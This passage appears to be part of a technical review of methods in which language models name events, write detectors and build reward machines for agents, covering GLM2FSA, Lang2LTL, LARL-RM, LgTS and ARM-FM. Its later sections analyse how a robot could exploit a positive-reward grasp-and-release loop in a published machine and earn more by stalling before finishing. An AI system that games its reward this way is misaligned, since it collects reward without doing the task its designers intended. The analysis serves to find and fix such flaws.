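Alignment also works only on words. GLM2FSA has no detectors, and in its tests the labels came from small models of the environment, which people wrote along with the formal requirements. When a check failed, the method could query GPT-3 for more detailed steps, or a person could read the failing run and change the prompt. The automaton for crossing the road at a traffic light needed two such corrections by hand. The first added a missing action, walking up to the crossing. The second dealt with a light that turns red again while the agent waits for cars. *Turn green*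 was in the vocabulary, but only the guard for the second step used it, so the automaton never checked whether the light was still green after that step. The corrected last step requires a green light and no cars at the same moment.

### Matching phrases to a map

A designer can avoid loose phrases by starting from propositions the system can already check. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that follow natural-language commands. Its system, Lang2LTL, starts with a database of landmarks. Each entry has a name, a description such as the street and type of shop, and a function that computes from the robot's state whether the proposition is true. For a drone, the function tests whether the drone is close to the landmark. Every proposition therefore has a detector before anyone gives a command.

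Suppose the command is to go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank. The system handles it in three stages:

1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. A language model converts each phrase, and each landmark's description, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a phrase with embedding a and a landmark with embedding b, the system computes the cosine similarity a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖) and chooses the landmark with the highest value. Here it chooses *walmart* and *chase*.
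3. The system replaces the phrases with letters, giving "Go to A, but only after visiting B". A translation model turns this into a formula of linear temporal logic, F A ∧ (¬A U B), which requires that A eventually happens and that it does not happen until B does. The system then puts the landmarks' names back in place of the letters.

Any such formula can be converted into an automaton, so it serves the same purpose as GLM2FSA's list of steps. Unlike in GLM2FSA, the model's words are used only to select propositions from the database and never become propositions themselves.

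On 2,100 commands about 21 cities, the first stage was right 98.0% of the time and the second 98.2%. The complete system was right 81.8% of the time, so most of its errors came from translating the structure of the command rather than choosing the events. The matching test was fairly easy, though, because GPT-4 wrote the test phrases from the database entries, so a phrase such as "Chinese cafe on South King Street" repeats words from the entry it should match. People who call a place by a nickname would give the system fewer words to match.

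The second stage always chooses the most similar landmark, with no minimum score. If a user asks for a cinema and the database has none, the robot gets a formula that looks correct but refers to whichever landmark is most similar to a cinema. If the database has two Starbucks with the same description, the system picks one at random. Liu and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the user instead.

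For comparison, they also had GPT-4 do the whole translation from a single prompt. GPT-4 did better when they left the list of landmarks out of the prompt, which suggests that listing the vocabulary did not by itself help a 2023 model use it.

### Looking for a proposition in an image

Most environments have no database with a ready-made function for each proposition. Yang, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, instead used a vision model to check propositions in camera images. They first changed how the language model names propositions by requiring GPT-4 to give every action in its instructions a precondition and an effect, each written as a set of propositions. For crossing the road, the precondition was that the light is green and the agent is at the crossing, and the effect was that the agent is on the other side.

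This also replaces GLM2FSA's momentary *turn green* with a lasting proposition, "the traffic light is green", which one photograph can settle.

The detector is Grounded-SAM, an open-vocabulary model, which means that it searches an image for whatever a piece of text describes instead of choosing from a fixed set of object types. It returns a confidence score, or zero if it finds nothing. The method converts the score into one of three values:

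- above 0.45, the proposition is true
- below 0.2, it is false
- in between, it is uncertain

When a proposition is uncertain, the controller stays in its current state and the agent does nothing. In one sequence of street images, Grounded-SAM misclassified a red light as green with a score of 0.4. The agent waited because that score fell in the uncertain range, but with a single threshold at 0.3, it could have crossed on red.

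Yang, Neary and Topcu chose the two thresholds using Argoverse, a set of labeled driving images. With these thresholds, 98.3% of the "true" results and 97.5% of the "false" results were correct. They take the lower figure as the chance that any one result is correct. If the automaton passes the formal check, this gives a lower bound of 0.975^N for N results in a row. The bound is about 88% for the five results in their road-crossing example and would be about 28% for 50 results.

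The bound also requires the images in the task to resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. The researchers measured the 97.5% figure on driving scenes, but they used it and the same thresholds for a robot arm that removes red blocks from a table and leaves yellow ones. There is no good reason to trust the figure for that task.

Objects that are out of sight don't fall in the uncertain range. A car hidden behind a van gets a score of zero, the same as if there were no car, and zero counts as false. A guard such as "no car is coming" would be satisfied in both cases. An uncertain result can also make a reward machine miss an event if the proposition is true only momentarily.

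GPT-4's conditions for crossing the road had a more basic gap, because they didn't mention cars. There was no detector for cars, but the automaton still passed its formal check, which required only that the agent never cross unless the light is green. People wrote that requirement, the model of the environment, and the labels on the driving images.

### Arranging the environment's own events

In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) brought these ideas to reward machines with a system called LARL-RM. They criticize GLM2FSA for mapping verb phrases onto a set that an expert must define in advance. This criticism is only partly fair, because GLM2FSA's fixed set consists of keywords, and the verb phrases come from the model's own text. LARL-RM's main prompt itself contains a predefined list of propositions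 and actions.

The example for LARL-RM is a self-driving car that must reach an intersection, turn right and continue to a second intersection. The environment reports five propositions: J and b for the two intersections, g for a green light, c for a car and p for a pedestrian. LARL-RM first prompts GPT-3.5, in the role of an expert on American traffic rules, to explain how to make a right turn. It then prompts the model to map the resulting steps onto the listed propositions and actions, and uses a third prompt to get states and transitions. One automaton produced this way had the guard J ∧ g ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬p, which holds when the car is at the first intersection, the light is green, and no other car or pedestrian is in the way.

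GPT-3.5's advice also included moving into the rightmost lane and using the turn signal. The list has no proposition or action for either, and the mapping prompt has no option for a step without a match, so the model must either drop such a step or match it to something unrelated. Dropping it is harmless here because the environment doesn't reward signaling.

The environment supplies the rewards as well as the labels. GPT-3.5's automaton only separates label traces that might earn a reward from those that can't, and the learning algorithm uses this to narrow its search for the true reward machine. If the agent earns a reward on a trace that the automaton rejects, the automaton must be wrong. LARL-RM then adds that trace to the prompt and uses GPT-3.5 to generate a new automaton. After a set number of attempts, it stops using the language model and learns from the labels and rewards alone.

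Suppose GPT-3.5 put an invented event, *signal_on*, into a guard. The environment never reports it, so it is false in every label. If the automaton requires *signal_on* to be true to reach its accepting state, it rejects every trace, and the first rewarded episode exposes the error. If the guard requires *signal_on* to be false, that condition always holds and has no effect.

The check can detect unnecessary conditions in an automaton but not missing ones. An automaton that omits pedestrians accepts too many traces, and no rewarded trace can contradict it. It narrows the search less than it could, but it can't make the agent's reward wrong. In the second test, the first automaton required the car to pass through J, although the environment rewarded it for reaching its destination by any route. A rewarded trace that avoided J contradicted this automaton, and the next one left J out.

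Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also describe a variant whose prompt has no list. The prompt contains example automata, which may be for unrelated tasks, and a request for one that fits the new task. The model then has to name the propositions itself, and those names are useful only if they match the labels the environment already provides.

### When the prompt gives only names

In LARL-RM, a bad choice by the language model can slow learning but cannot change what finally earns a reward. *LgTS* (Shukla, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the model more influence by also rewarding the agent for reaching each intermediate goal the model proposes, although people still set the final goal.

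One of their tasks is another gridworld with keys, a locked door and a green goal square, plus lava to avoid. The prompt lists six objects, *Key1*, *Key2*, *Door*, *Lava*, *Green_Goal* and *OutsideRoom*, and three predicates, *At*, *Holding* and *Unlocked*. Combining a predicate with an object gives a proposition, such as *Holding(Key1)*. The open model Llama 2 had to propose four different sequences of propositions leading from the start to the goal. Shukla and colleagues assume that the agent has sensors for all of these propositions and a labeling function that returns which ones are true.

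Two of the four sequences in their example were impossible. In one, the agent unlocked the door without a key, and in the other, it reached the goal without unlocking the door. The system combines all the sequences into one graph and lets the agent practice the steps, favoring those on which it makes progress. The agent therefore wastes some practice on impossible steps but can still complete the task as long as another sequence works.

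The system sends the prompt again if a sequence has the wrong format, start or goal, but it doesn't check whether the propositions in between make sense. Three predicates and six objects give 18 combinations, including *Unlocked(Lava)* and *Holding(Door)*, and the prompt doesn't specify which predicates fit which objects. *Unlocked(Lava)* would pass because it uses only words from the list, but the labeling function would never return true for it, so the agent could never earn the reward for that step.

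The researchers measured such mistakes by counting how many nodes and edges they would have to change to make the model's graph match one based on an expert's formula. The expert's graph for the key-and-door task has five nodes and five edges.

| Task and prompt | Language model | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and door | Llama 2 | 2.1 |
| Keys and door, with one to three irrelevant objects | Llama 2 | 3.4 |
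| Search and rescue, with debris to move | Llama 2 | 7.3 |
| Same, with a list of which predicates fit which objects | Llama 2 | 4.6 |
| Same, without that list | GPT-4 | 5.1 |

The irrelevant objects were kitchen items such as an apple or a plate, and some of the proposed sequences included them. In the search-and-rescue task, the researchers had added a *moving* predicate for the debris, but Llama 2 also applied it to the fire extinguisher and the door. Specifying which predicates fit which objects reduced the distance slightly more than switching to GPT-4 did. The distance is a rough measure because it counts a harmless extra path the same as a missing step.

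In another test, the researchers replaced some words in the prompt with synonyms from a thesaurus, so that *Door* might become *Gate* and *Key* might become *Code*. The agent's success rate fell from 92% to 81%, although the task and the sensors were the same. "Code" is a synonym for "key" only in the sense of a cipher, which is not an object the agent can pick up. The model had no access to the gridworld or the sensors, so it could infer what a sensor detects only from the word. Shukla and colleagues therefore warn that wrong descriptions can lead to harmful intermediate goals, and they propose using vision-language models to identify the objects so that people don't have to list them.

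## Event names and Python detectors written by a language model: ARM-FM

In LgTS, the language model could only guess from a sensor's name what the sensor detected. In ARM-FM, by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the language model doesn't have to guess, because it invents the event names and writes the Python functions that detect the events. It works from an English description of the task and a picture of the environment, and it also produces the reward machine and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "Pick up a blue key". The agent receives the current instruction as an embedding along with its observation, so what it learns under one instruction can carry over to similar ones.

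The paper appeared in October 2025, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues published a revised version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. All the main experiments except those on XLand-MiniGrid used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. A current model would probably make fewer of the mistakes described below.

ARM-FM uses four prompts. A generator writes the reward machine and a critic reviews it, then another generator and critic do the same for the detectors. Each critic either approves the draft or lists required changes, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. A person can also check the result. The published prompts are for DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. Prompts for other environments differ only in the mission and the details of the simulator's code.

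### Rules for naming events

The machine generator's prompt describes the objects, the mission and the six available actions, and sets rules for the reward machine. Every event must be a Boolean predicate of the environment state, so raw actions can't be events. In MiniGrid, an agent can take the "pickup" action with nothing in front of it. If that action were an event, the agent could earn the reward by trying to pick up a key that isn't there. The event *has_key* avoids this because it is true only if the pickup worked.

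The machine must also have as few states and transitions as possible. Each state lists the events that matter there, and a single "else" transition back to the same state covers all other events.

Event names must be valid Python function names, and the model is not allowed to add comments. The prompt for writing detectors contains the machine but not the mission, so the name has to serve as the event's definition. The meaning of *has_key* is fairly clear, but *at_door* could mean standing in the doorway or in front of it, and the model has to choose when it writes the code.

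The required format also increases the number of event names. Each transition has one event name instead of a guard with "and" and "not", so every combination needs its own name. The DoorKey machine has both *has_key* and *not_has_key*, and another machine has *on_purple_door_and_has_key*. The model writes a separate function for each name, and nothing ensures that two functions about the same fact are consistent. Two events can also be true at the same step. In the paper's formal definition, the labeling function returns one event per step, but the prompts contain no rule for choosing between two functions that both return true.

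### Compactness and edge cases

The machine critic checks the draft for compactness, Boolean events, coverage, rewards and penalties, mission logic and format. Some of these criteria conflict. The critic must make sure all irrelevant or zero-reward events go into "else" to keep the machine compact, but it must also look for missing edge cases and suggest penalties for failures that the machine punishes too lightly.

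Suppose the agent drops the key before reaching the door. To register this, the DoorKey machine needs another event, another transition, a penalty and another detector, which make it more complete but longer. The prompts don't define "irrelevant", so the language model has to decide whether the drop is irrelevant. The coverage rule doesn't help much, because any change that falls under "else" satisfies it, and every state has an "else" transition. A machine that ignores a dropped key therefore satisfies the rule.

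A critic that applied the rule about zero-reward events literally would reject any transition that changes the machine state without giving a reward, because "else" never changes the state. The clean-cup machine had two such transitions, for picking up the clean cup and for losing it. Under this rule, an ARM-FM machine could record a fact only if the model also attached a reward or penalty to it.

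There is good evidence that a second pass finds parts the first one missed. In *LLM-Based Automated State Machine Generation and Assessment*, Abdelrahman Ibrahim, Miller and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write state machines in UML, a standard notation for software design, from descriptions of systems such as a printer and a dishwasher. With a single prompt, the parts the model included were almost always at least partly right, but it recovered only 67% of the expected parts and 55% of the guards. A second prompt had the model check its draft for six common errors, including missing transitions and incomplete labels, which raised the figures to 85% and 80%. The second set of results also covered two more systems and used more worked examples, but the extra examples accounted for little of the gain. This prompt explained each error and showed how to fix it, whereas ARM-FM's critic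 has a general instruction to find missing edge cases.

### Detectors that read the simulator

The third prompt contains the finished machine, and the model has to write one Python function for each event. Each function takes the simulator's environment object, `env`, as its only argument and returns true or false. For DoorKey, the functions may use only the following information.

| Attribute or method | What it gives |
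|---|---|
| `env.grid.get(i, j)` | the object in a given cell |
| `env.agent_pos` | the agent's position |
| `env.agent_dir` | the direction the agent faces, from 0 to 3 |
| `env.carrying` | the object the agent holds, or `None` |
| `env.width`, `env.height` | the size of the grid |
| `.is_open`, `.is_locked` | whether a door is open or locked |
| `.type` | the kind of object, such as a key or a goal |

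This list gives the detectors access to simulator state. A function can look up any cell in the grid, including cells outside the agent's view, and can check whether a door is open without interpreting an image. If the code is correct, the label is correct at every step, so the agent doesn't need a belief over machine states.

However, the detectors work only where such variables exist. Parac, Ardon and colleagues make this objection, describing ARM-FM's detectors as built from the environment's source code. Their own system instead labels images with a vision-language model. As with the cup robot, the limitation applies even after training, because an ARM-FM agent follows the instruction for the current machine state, and tracking that state requires the detectors.

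For DoorKey, the model needed only the short list above, not the full source code, but someone who knew the simulator had to supply that list. That person's choices limit what any detector can test. The machine generator doesn't receive the list, so it can name events that no permitted function could detect. For example, it might name an event for reaching the door within 20 steps, although nothing on the list counts steps.

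The prompts for the detector generator and its critic also define events differently. The generator must write a function that returns true if the condition *holds* in the current state, but the critic checks that the function returns true only when the condition *becomes* true. A function that reads `env.carrying` can't detect the moment of the pickup, because it would also need the previous state, which is not on the list. If the critic applied its wording strictly, it would have to reject this detector, and the generator could not fix it.

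In the DoorKey machine, it usually doesn't matter that a function keeps returning true. Once *has_key* has moved the machine to its next state, no transition from that state depends on *has_key*. But it does matter if a condition is already true when the machine enters a state with a transition that depends on it, as with the door that was open from the beginning.

### How reliable is a critic that only reads code?

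The detector critic receives the mission, the event names and the list of attributes. It checks for missing or misnamed functions and faulty logic, and suggests exact fixes. Its prompt includes the functions' code but no results from running them in the environment.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested several models on a similar task. Each model read a written requirement and a short Python program, then decided, without running the program, whether it met the requirement. Half the programs were correct and half contained a known bug. The table shows how often GPT-4o rejected correct programs from two standard collections, HumanEval and MBPP.

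| What GPT-4o had to provide | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| Verdict, explanation and corrected code | 73.2% | 87.9% |

On MBPP, adding explanations reduced the number of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted from 19 to 0, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

ARM-FM's detector critic also has to explain problems and propose fixes, and in the main experiments it was GPT-4o too. The rates may not carry over exactly, because ARM-FM's critic gives its verdict after its comments, whereas Jin and Chen's prompt put the verdict first. Still, the results suggest that the critic is more likely to reject a correct detector than to approve a faulty one. A mistaken rejection can do damage in a loop, because the generator then rewrites correct code. Across the five models that Jin and Chen tested,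 14% of the mistaken rejections relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. For example, a critic might wrongly require *has_key* to also check whether the agent is near the door. The generator would then add a condition that makes the machine miss the pickup.

### A thousand tasks judged by another model

Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested how well open models of different sizes from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families could write reward machines, Python detectors and state instructions. Each model had to write all three for the first 1,000 tasks from a benchmark in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of gridworlds that generates tasks by combining goals, rules and objects. In one task, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns them into a red circle, which the agent must move to a green goal. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, judged whether the results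 were correct.

Larger models did better, with Qwen3-32B among the strongest. Mistral-Small was better at writing valid machines than correct detector code. This may be because writing a machine mostly means restating the order of the steps, while writing the code also requires using the simulator's attributes correctly.

A judge's approval means that a second model read the machine and the code and found no fault. It doesn't establish that the code runs, that a detector returns true at the right step, or that an agent trained on the resulting rewards completes the task. In 37% of the cases that *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined in which judges had approved faulty code, the judge had missed wrong behavior, such as the lack of a null check that the description explicitly required. ARM-FM's detectors need null checks too, because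 `env.carrying` is `None` whenever the agent's hands are empty, and trying to read the carried object's type then stops the program with an error.

The judge's errors also affect the scores. Let c be the true share of correct results, f the share of correct results that the judge rejects, and a the share of faulty results that it accepts. The share that passes is then

s = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)a.

With GPT-4o's verdict-only error rates on MBPP, f is 0.359 and a is 0.037. A model that is right 80% of the time would then score 52%, and one that is right 50% of the time would score 34%. Both scores are much too low, but the ranking is correct, as it always is when f and a are the same for every model and add up to less than 1. The finding that larger models score higher is therefore more trustworthy than any particular score.

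However, the judge may have favored some models over others. Jin and Chen cite research showing that language models can favor text resembling their own output, and the judge came from the same family as one of the best generators. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used a judge that had not written any of the entries, so it did not grade its own work, but it could still have preferred its family's style. Judge bias could also explain the finding about Mistral-Small, because a judge that rejects correct code more often than correct machines would make any model look worse at code.

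Language models are imperfect graders even when they have a reference solution. Abdelrahman Ibrahim and colleagues gave three models an expert's state machine and a scoring sheet, then compared the models' grades with human raters' grades. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was between 0.59 and 0.69. The models often gave no credit where people gave partial credit.

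Other tests don't need a judge. Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared each generated machine with an expert's. In XLand-MiniGrid, the simulator already computes whether the final goal has been reached, so a researcher could run the last detector in many states and compare its outputs with the simulator's. Training an agent is a more demanding test. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a single agent on ten of the XLand tasks at once, and it maintained a high success rate. In the MiniGrid experiments with GPT-4o's machines, agents achieved near-perfect reward on three long tasks where the baselines made no progress. These results show that the events were useful for training, although people had corrected some of the machines beforehand.

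### What people had to correct

The paper lists the human interventions in a table. In UnlockPickup, the machine had no event for dropping the key. In KeyCorridor, the events were too sparse. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, people had to rescale the reward values. The other environments in the table needed no intervention.

The missing event in UnlockPickup, dropping the key, is the same kind of omission as the cup slipping from the gripper. Without it, the machine stays in the state for opening the door after the agent drops the key, so the agent is still instructed to open the door when it should go back for the key. The published machine that fits the paper's description of UnlockPickup is named UnlockToUnlock. In that machine, losing the yellow key gives a penalty of 0.1 and returns the machine to its initial state.

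That penalty cancels the reward of 0.1 for picking up the key, so the agent can't increase its total reward by dropping the key and picking it up again. Creus Castanyer and colleagues require that no loop in a machine have a positive total reward. With discounting, picking up the key and then dropping it still yields a small gain, because the penalty comes later than the reward. With their discount factor of 0.99, an agent that alternated between the two forever would earn about 0.05 from the first pickup onward, compared with 0.1 for an agent that kept the key.

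In KeyCorridor, the problem was instead that a machine with too few events could reward the right behavior but seldom give an untrained agent any reward to learn from. The agent must search several rooms for a hidden key and then return to unlock the right door. Suppose it has a 1% chance of finding the key in an episode, and a 1% chance of unlocking the door once it has the key. If the only event is unlocking the door, the agent gets a reward about once in 10,000 episodes. If finding the key is also an event, it gets its first reward after about 100. The machine generator's prompt requires rewards frequent enough to guide the agent, but this requirement also conflicts with keeping the machine small.

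In Meta-World, the correction changed only the sizes of the rewards. Those sizes can matter even when every event is right, because ARM-FM adds the machine's reward to the environment's own. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also require the final reward to exceed the total the agent could collect without finishing. In the published Meta-World machine, the three intermediate rewards add up to 1.4 and the final reward is 1.5.

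Two of the three corrections therefore concerned the choice of events. The table records only the faults that someone noticed, so an environment that needed no help may still have a flawed detector. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that human checking improves the results but isn't strictly necessary, and they suggest that formal verification could replace some of it. Someone would still have to write the requirements to verify, and verification would catch the missing key-drop event only if one of those requirements covered losing the key.

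## What the published ARM-FM detectors reward

ARM-FM's appendices contain six complete reward machines and the Python detectors for four of them, so a reader can trace what reward an agent would receive for a given sequence of events. Creus Castanyer and colleagues present these as the machines and detectors behind their experiments, but the listings may differ from the code they ran. In Craftium, a Minecraft-like game, the agent must collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. The printed machine moves from u1 to u2 when the agent gets stone, but its list of rewards assigns the stone reward to a move from u0 to u1. As printed, the machine rewards only wood. The trained agent learned the whole sequence, so the listing probably contains a copying error. Conclusions drawn from the printed code therefore only probably apply to the code that trained the agents.

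### A room defined by its columns

In UnlockToUnlock, the agent opens a yellow door with a yellow key, finds a red key behind it, and uses that to open a red door to the goal room. The machine's last step gives a reward of either 0.3 if `entered_goal_room` is true or 1 if `got_ball` is true.

The code for `entered_goal_room` returns `env.agent_pos[0] < 5`, which is true whenever the agent stands in columns 0 to 4. This is correct only on a map where the goal room fills those columns. A comment above the line calls it an "example check", which suggests the model wrote a placeholder. The prompt forbids comments, so the critic had a reason to reject the function but did not. The model may have lacked the information to write a better check, because the attributes in the published prompt describe cells and positions but not rooms.

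The Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments*, part of the official MiniGrid documentation, builds a map on which the same test fails. A wall runs down column 5, with a locked door at (5, 6), the key on the left and the goal on the right. An agent unlocks the door from (4, 6), where its x-coordinate is already below 5. If the reward machine's next transition depended on `entered_goal_room`, the machine would give a reward of 0.3 at the next step, before the agent had gone through the door. Once the agent was in the right-hand room, `entered_goal_room` would return false.

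A detector can use the same permitted attributes to recognize the room on any map. It could start from the ball's cell, spread to neighboring cells until it meets walls or doors, and check whether the agent is in one of the cells it reached.

Entering the room also moves the machine to its final state, where it gives no further reward. If the ball is inside the goal room, the agent normally has to enter before it can pick the ball up, so the machine gives the 0.3 reward for entering but never the reward of 1 for picking up the ball. The environment's own reward still gives the agent an incentive to finish the task.

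### Two colored doors and no ball

In KeyCorridor, the hidden key opens a door with an object behind it. According to Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the official task description, the episode ends when the agent picks up the correct object or runs out of time. The published machine rewards the steps before the pickup.

| Move | What the detector checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| u0 → u1 | agent stands in the purple doorway without a key | 0.1 |
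| u1 → u2 | agent holds a key | 0.2 |
| u2 → u3 | agent stands in the purple doorway with a key | 0.25 |
| u2 or u3 → u4 | agent stands in the open red doorway | 0.5 |

The machine is finished once the agent stands in the red doorway, and no event covers picking up the object. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) explains that in the same kind of task, the agent can pick up the ball only after dropping the key. The machine has no event for dropping the key either, so the agent's instruction doesn't change when it does. The agents still achieved near-perfect reward, presumably because the environment's own reward was enough to teach the last few steps once the machine had led them to the right room.

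The code also includes a function, `reached_goal`, that checks whether the agent stands on a goal square. No transition in the machine uses it, so it cannot affect the reward, and no goal square appears in the documentation for KeyCorridor. The critic's prompt, however, includes a rule against unused functions. A person had asked for a denser machine in this environment, and `reached_goal` may be left over from the earlier version.

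The colors are a bigger limitation. The person had suggested general rewards for crossing doors or entering new rooms, but the resulting machine rewards a purple door and a red one, which suits a particular map. In *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (2023), the KeyCorridor map has a locked purple door with a red ball behind it. There the agent could satisfy the machine's first event only by unlocking the purple door, dropping the key and stepping into the doorway. The map has no red door to open, so the machine could never reach u4.

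MiniGrid normally generates a new KeyCorridor grid for every episode, and *Rank the Episodes* (2021) shows four examples. *RIDE* (2020) lists six possible object colors. If each color were equally likely for the locked door, the door would be red in only one map in six. The detectors therefore make sense only if the researchers kept the map fixed or controlled its colors.

The DoorKey detectors avoid this problem because they don't name a color or a coordinate. They search the grid for any open door and look up the type of object under the agent. This fits the finding that ARM-FM worked on DoorKey maps whose layout changed every episode. KeyCorridor could use a similar test, such as whether the agent stands in an open doorway of the same color as the key it carries.

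### When two events are true at once

ARM-FM's formal definition allows one event per step, but several of its Python functions can return true in the same step. This rarely matters in the gridworlds, since an agent can't be in two doorways at once. It matters more in Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, such as picking up a puck and placing it at a goal. The paper prints one machine for all the Meta-World tasks.

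| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | `near_object` | u1 | +0.2 |
| u0 | `grasp_success` | u2 | +0.4 |
| u1 | `grasp_success` | u2 | +0.4 |
| u1 | `not_near_object` | u0 | −0.2 |
| u2 | `not_grasp_success` | u0 | −0.4 |
| u2 | `object_near_goal` | u3 | +0.8 |
| u2 | `success` | u4 | +1.5 |
| u3 | `not_object_near_goal` | u2 | −0.8 |
| u3 | `success` | u4 | +1.5 |

Suppose the robot holds the puck, the machine is in u2, and one quick movement takes the puck all the way to the goal. `success` and `object_near_goal` are then both true, because a puck at the goal is also near it. If the program checks `success` first, the machine gives a reward of 1.5 and finishes. If it checks `object_near_goal` first, the machine gives 0.8 and moves to u3, then gives 1.5 at the next step, for a total of 2.3. But if the environment ends the episode on success, the second order gives only 0.8.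 The same movement can therefore earn three different rewards, depending on code that the paper doesn't include.

Letting go of the puck at the goal causes a worse conflict. In u2, `success` and `not_grasp_success` would both be true, and the machine would either give a reward of 1.5 or subtract 0.4 and return to u0. Because u0 has no transition for `success`, the robot would have to grasp the puck again after the penalty, even though it had already done the task.

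A fixed priority that checks `success` before everything else would make the reward unambiguous, but the robot would still earn 0.8 more by stopping near the goal for a step before completing the task.

### A loop with a positive reward

A robot can also collect rewards from the Meta-World machine indefinitely by picking up the puck and letting go of it.

| What the robot does | Event | Machine state | Reward | Total |
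|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves next to the puck | `near_object` | u0 → u1 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| grasps it | `grasp_success` | u1 → u2 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
| lets go | `not_grasp_success` | u2 → u0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| stays where it is | `near_object` | u0 → u1 | +0.2 | 0.4 |

After letting go, the robot is still next to the puck, so `near_object` is true at the next step and the machine gives the reward for approaching again, even though the robot didn't have to approach. Every further grasp and release adds 0.2.

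This breaks a condition of the paper's main theoretical result. Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that a policy that is optimal under the machine's rewards is also optimal for the original task, which gives a reward only at the goal, if the machine meets two conditions. The conditions are that no loop has a positive total reward and that the final reward exceeds what the agent could collect without finishing.

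They add that all the machines in the paper satisfy the condition on loops. The printed Meta-World machine does not, because its loop from u0 through u1 and u2 back to u0 has a total reward of 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = +0.2. The robot can repeat the loop, so the total reward it can collect without finishing is limited only by the length of the episode, which breaks the second condition too.

This happens because `not_grasp_success` covers two situations. The robot may have dropped the puck and still be beside it, or the puck may be out of reach. The machine should go back to u1 in the first case and to u0 in the second. The penalty of 0.4 fits the first case, because it cancels only the reward for grasping. But the machine always goes to u0, which fits the second case and lets the robot earn the approach reward again. Two separate events, such as `dropped_nearby` and `dropped_far_away`, would let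 the machine treat the cases differently. `near_object` already distinguishes them, but ARM-FM's format allows only one event name per transition.

Potential-based shaping, the remedy for the same problem in the cup task, would also remove the loop. The potentials could be the progress reward earned by each state: 0 for u0, 0.2 for u1, 0.6 for u2 and 1.4 for u3, with 2.9 for the final state. Discounting aside, six of the nine printed rewards already equal the difference between the potentials of their two states. The three exceptions are the transitions that skip a state:

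- grasping directly from u0 pays 0.4 and should pay 0.6
- letting go in u2 costs 0.4 and should cost 0.6
- succeeding directly from u2 pays 1.5 and should pay 2.3

The first two corrections fix the loop, and the third removes the advantage of stopping near the goal.

Whether a robot would actually prefer the loop depends on how fast it can open and close its gripper. Suppose the robot repeats the loop every five steps, grasping two steps after the approach reward and letting go two steps later. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is then worth, from the first approach reward onward,

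(0.2 + 0.4 × 0.99² − 0.4 × 0.99⁴) / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 4.2.

Finishing the task earns at most 2.9 from the machine, plus any reward from the environment. A ten-step loop, with the grasp after five steps and the release after nine, is worth only about 2.2. On most of the Meta-World tasks, agents with the machine succeeded more often than agents with only the sparse reward, so the loop evidently did not prevent learning in general.

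The printed rewards may also differ from the ones the language model first proposed. With the original values, the robot stopped at grasping the object and didn't move it to its destination, and a person rescaled some of the values. That person may have introduced the positive loop or left it in place. According to the paper, the person judged the events appropriate and didn't change them. However, `not_grasp_success` is too coarse for how the machine uses it.

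### How well the guarantee fits the other machines

The table compares all six machines with the two conditions. It leaves out the "else" transitions, which give no reward, and is based on the assumption that each Craftium reward belongs to the step it names.

| Machine | Highest total around a loop | Highest total before finishing | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | −0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |
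| UnlockToUnlock | 0 | 0.6 | 1 for the ball, 0.3 for the room |
| KeyCorridor | no loop | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Craftium | no loop | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Meta-World | +0.2 | 1.4 without repeating a loop | 1.5 |

KeyCorridor and Craftium fail the second condition, and so does UnlockToUnlock when the agent finishes by entering the room. This is mostly harmless in KeyCorridor and Craftium because their machines have no loops, so an agent that has collected the intermediate rewards can only gain by going on to the final one.

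The two conditions don't guarantee what the proposition states, either. Raising the penalty for letting go to 0.6, with nothing else changed, fixes the Meta-World loop and satisfies both conditions. A robot that can complete the task in one step from u2 then earns 1.5 if it does so, but 0.8 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.3, if it first stops near the goal. The machine's rewards therefore favor the slower route, even though the faster one is better under the original task's single discounted reward. The proof sketch describes the intermediate rewards as a form of potential-based shaping, but that method requires the reward for every transition to follow the same formula, including transitions that skip a state.

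### Testing detectors before training

Unit tests, which run code on a few situations with known answers, would reveal most of these faults. They are easy to write for MiniGrid because one line of code places a locked door in a chosen cell and another places a key, as the Farama Foundation's tutorial shows. The following tests compare what each function's name suggests with what the printed code would return.

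| Function | Test state | Expected | Printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| `got_y_key` | agent holds a red key | false | false |
| `entered_goal_room` | agent at x = 4, goal room on the right | false | true |
| `entered_goal_room` | agent at x = 7, inside that goal room | true | false |
| `opened_red_door` | agent has opened the red door but not stepped into it | true | false |
| `lost_y_key` | start of the episode, agent has never held a key | false | true |

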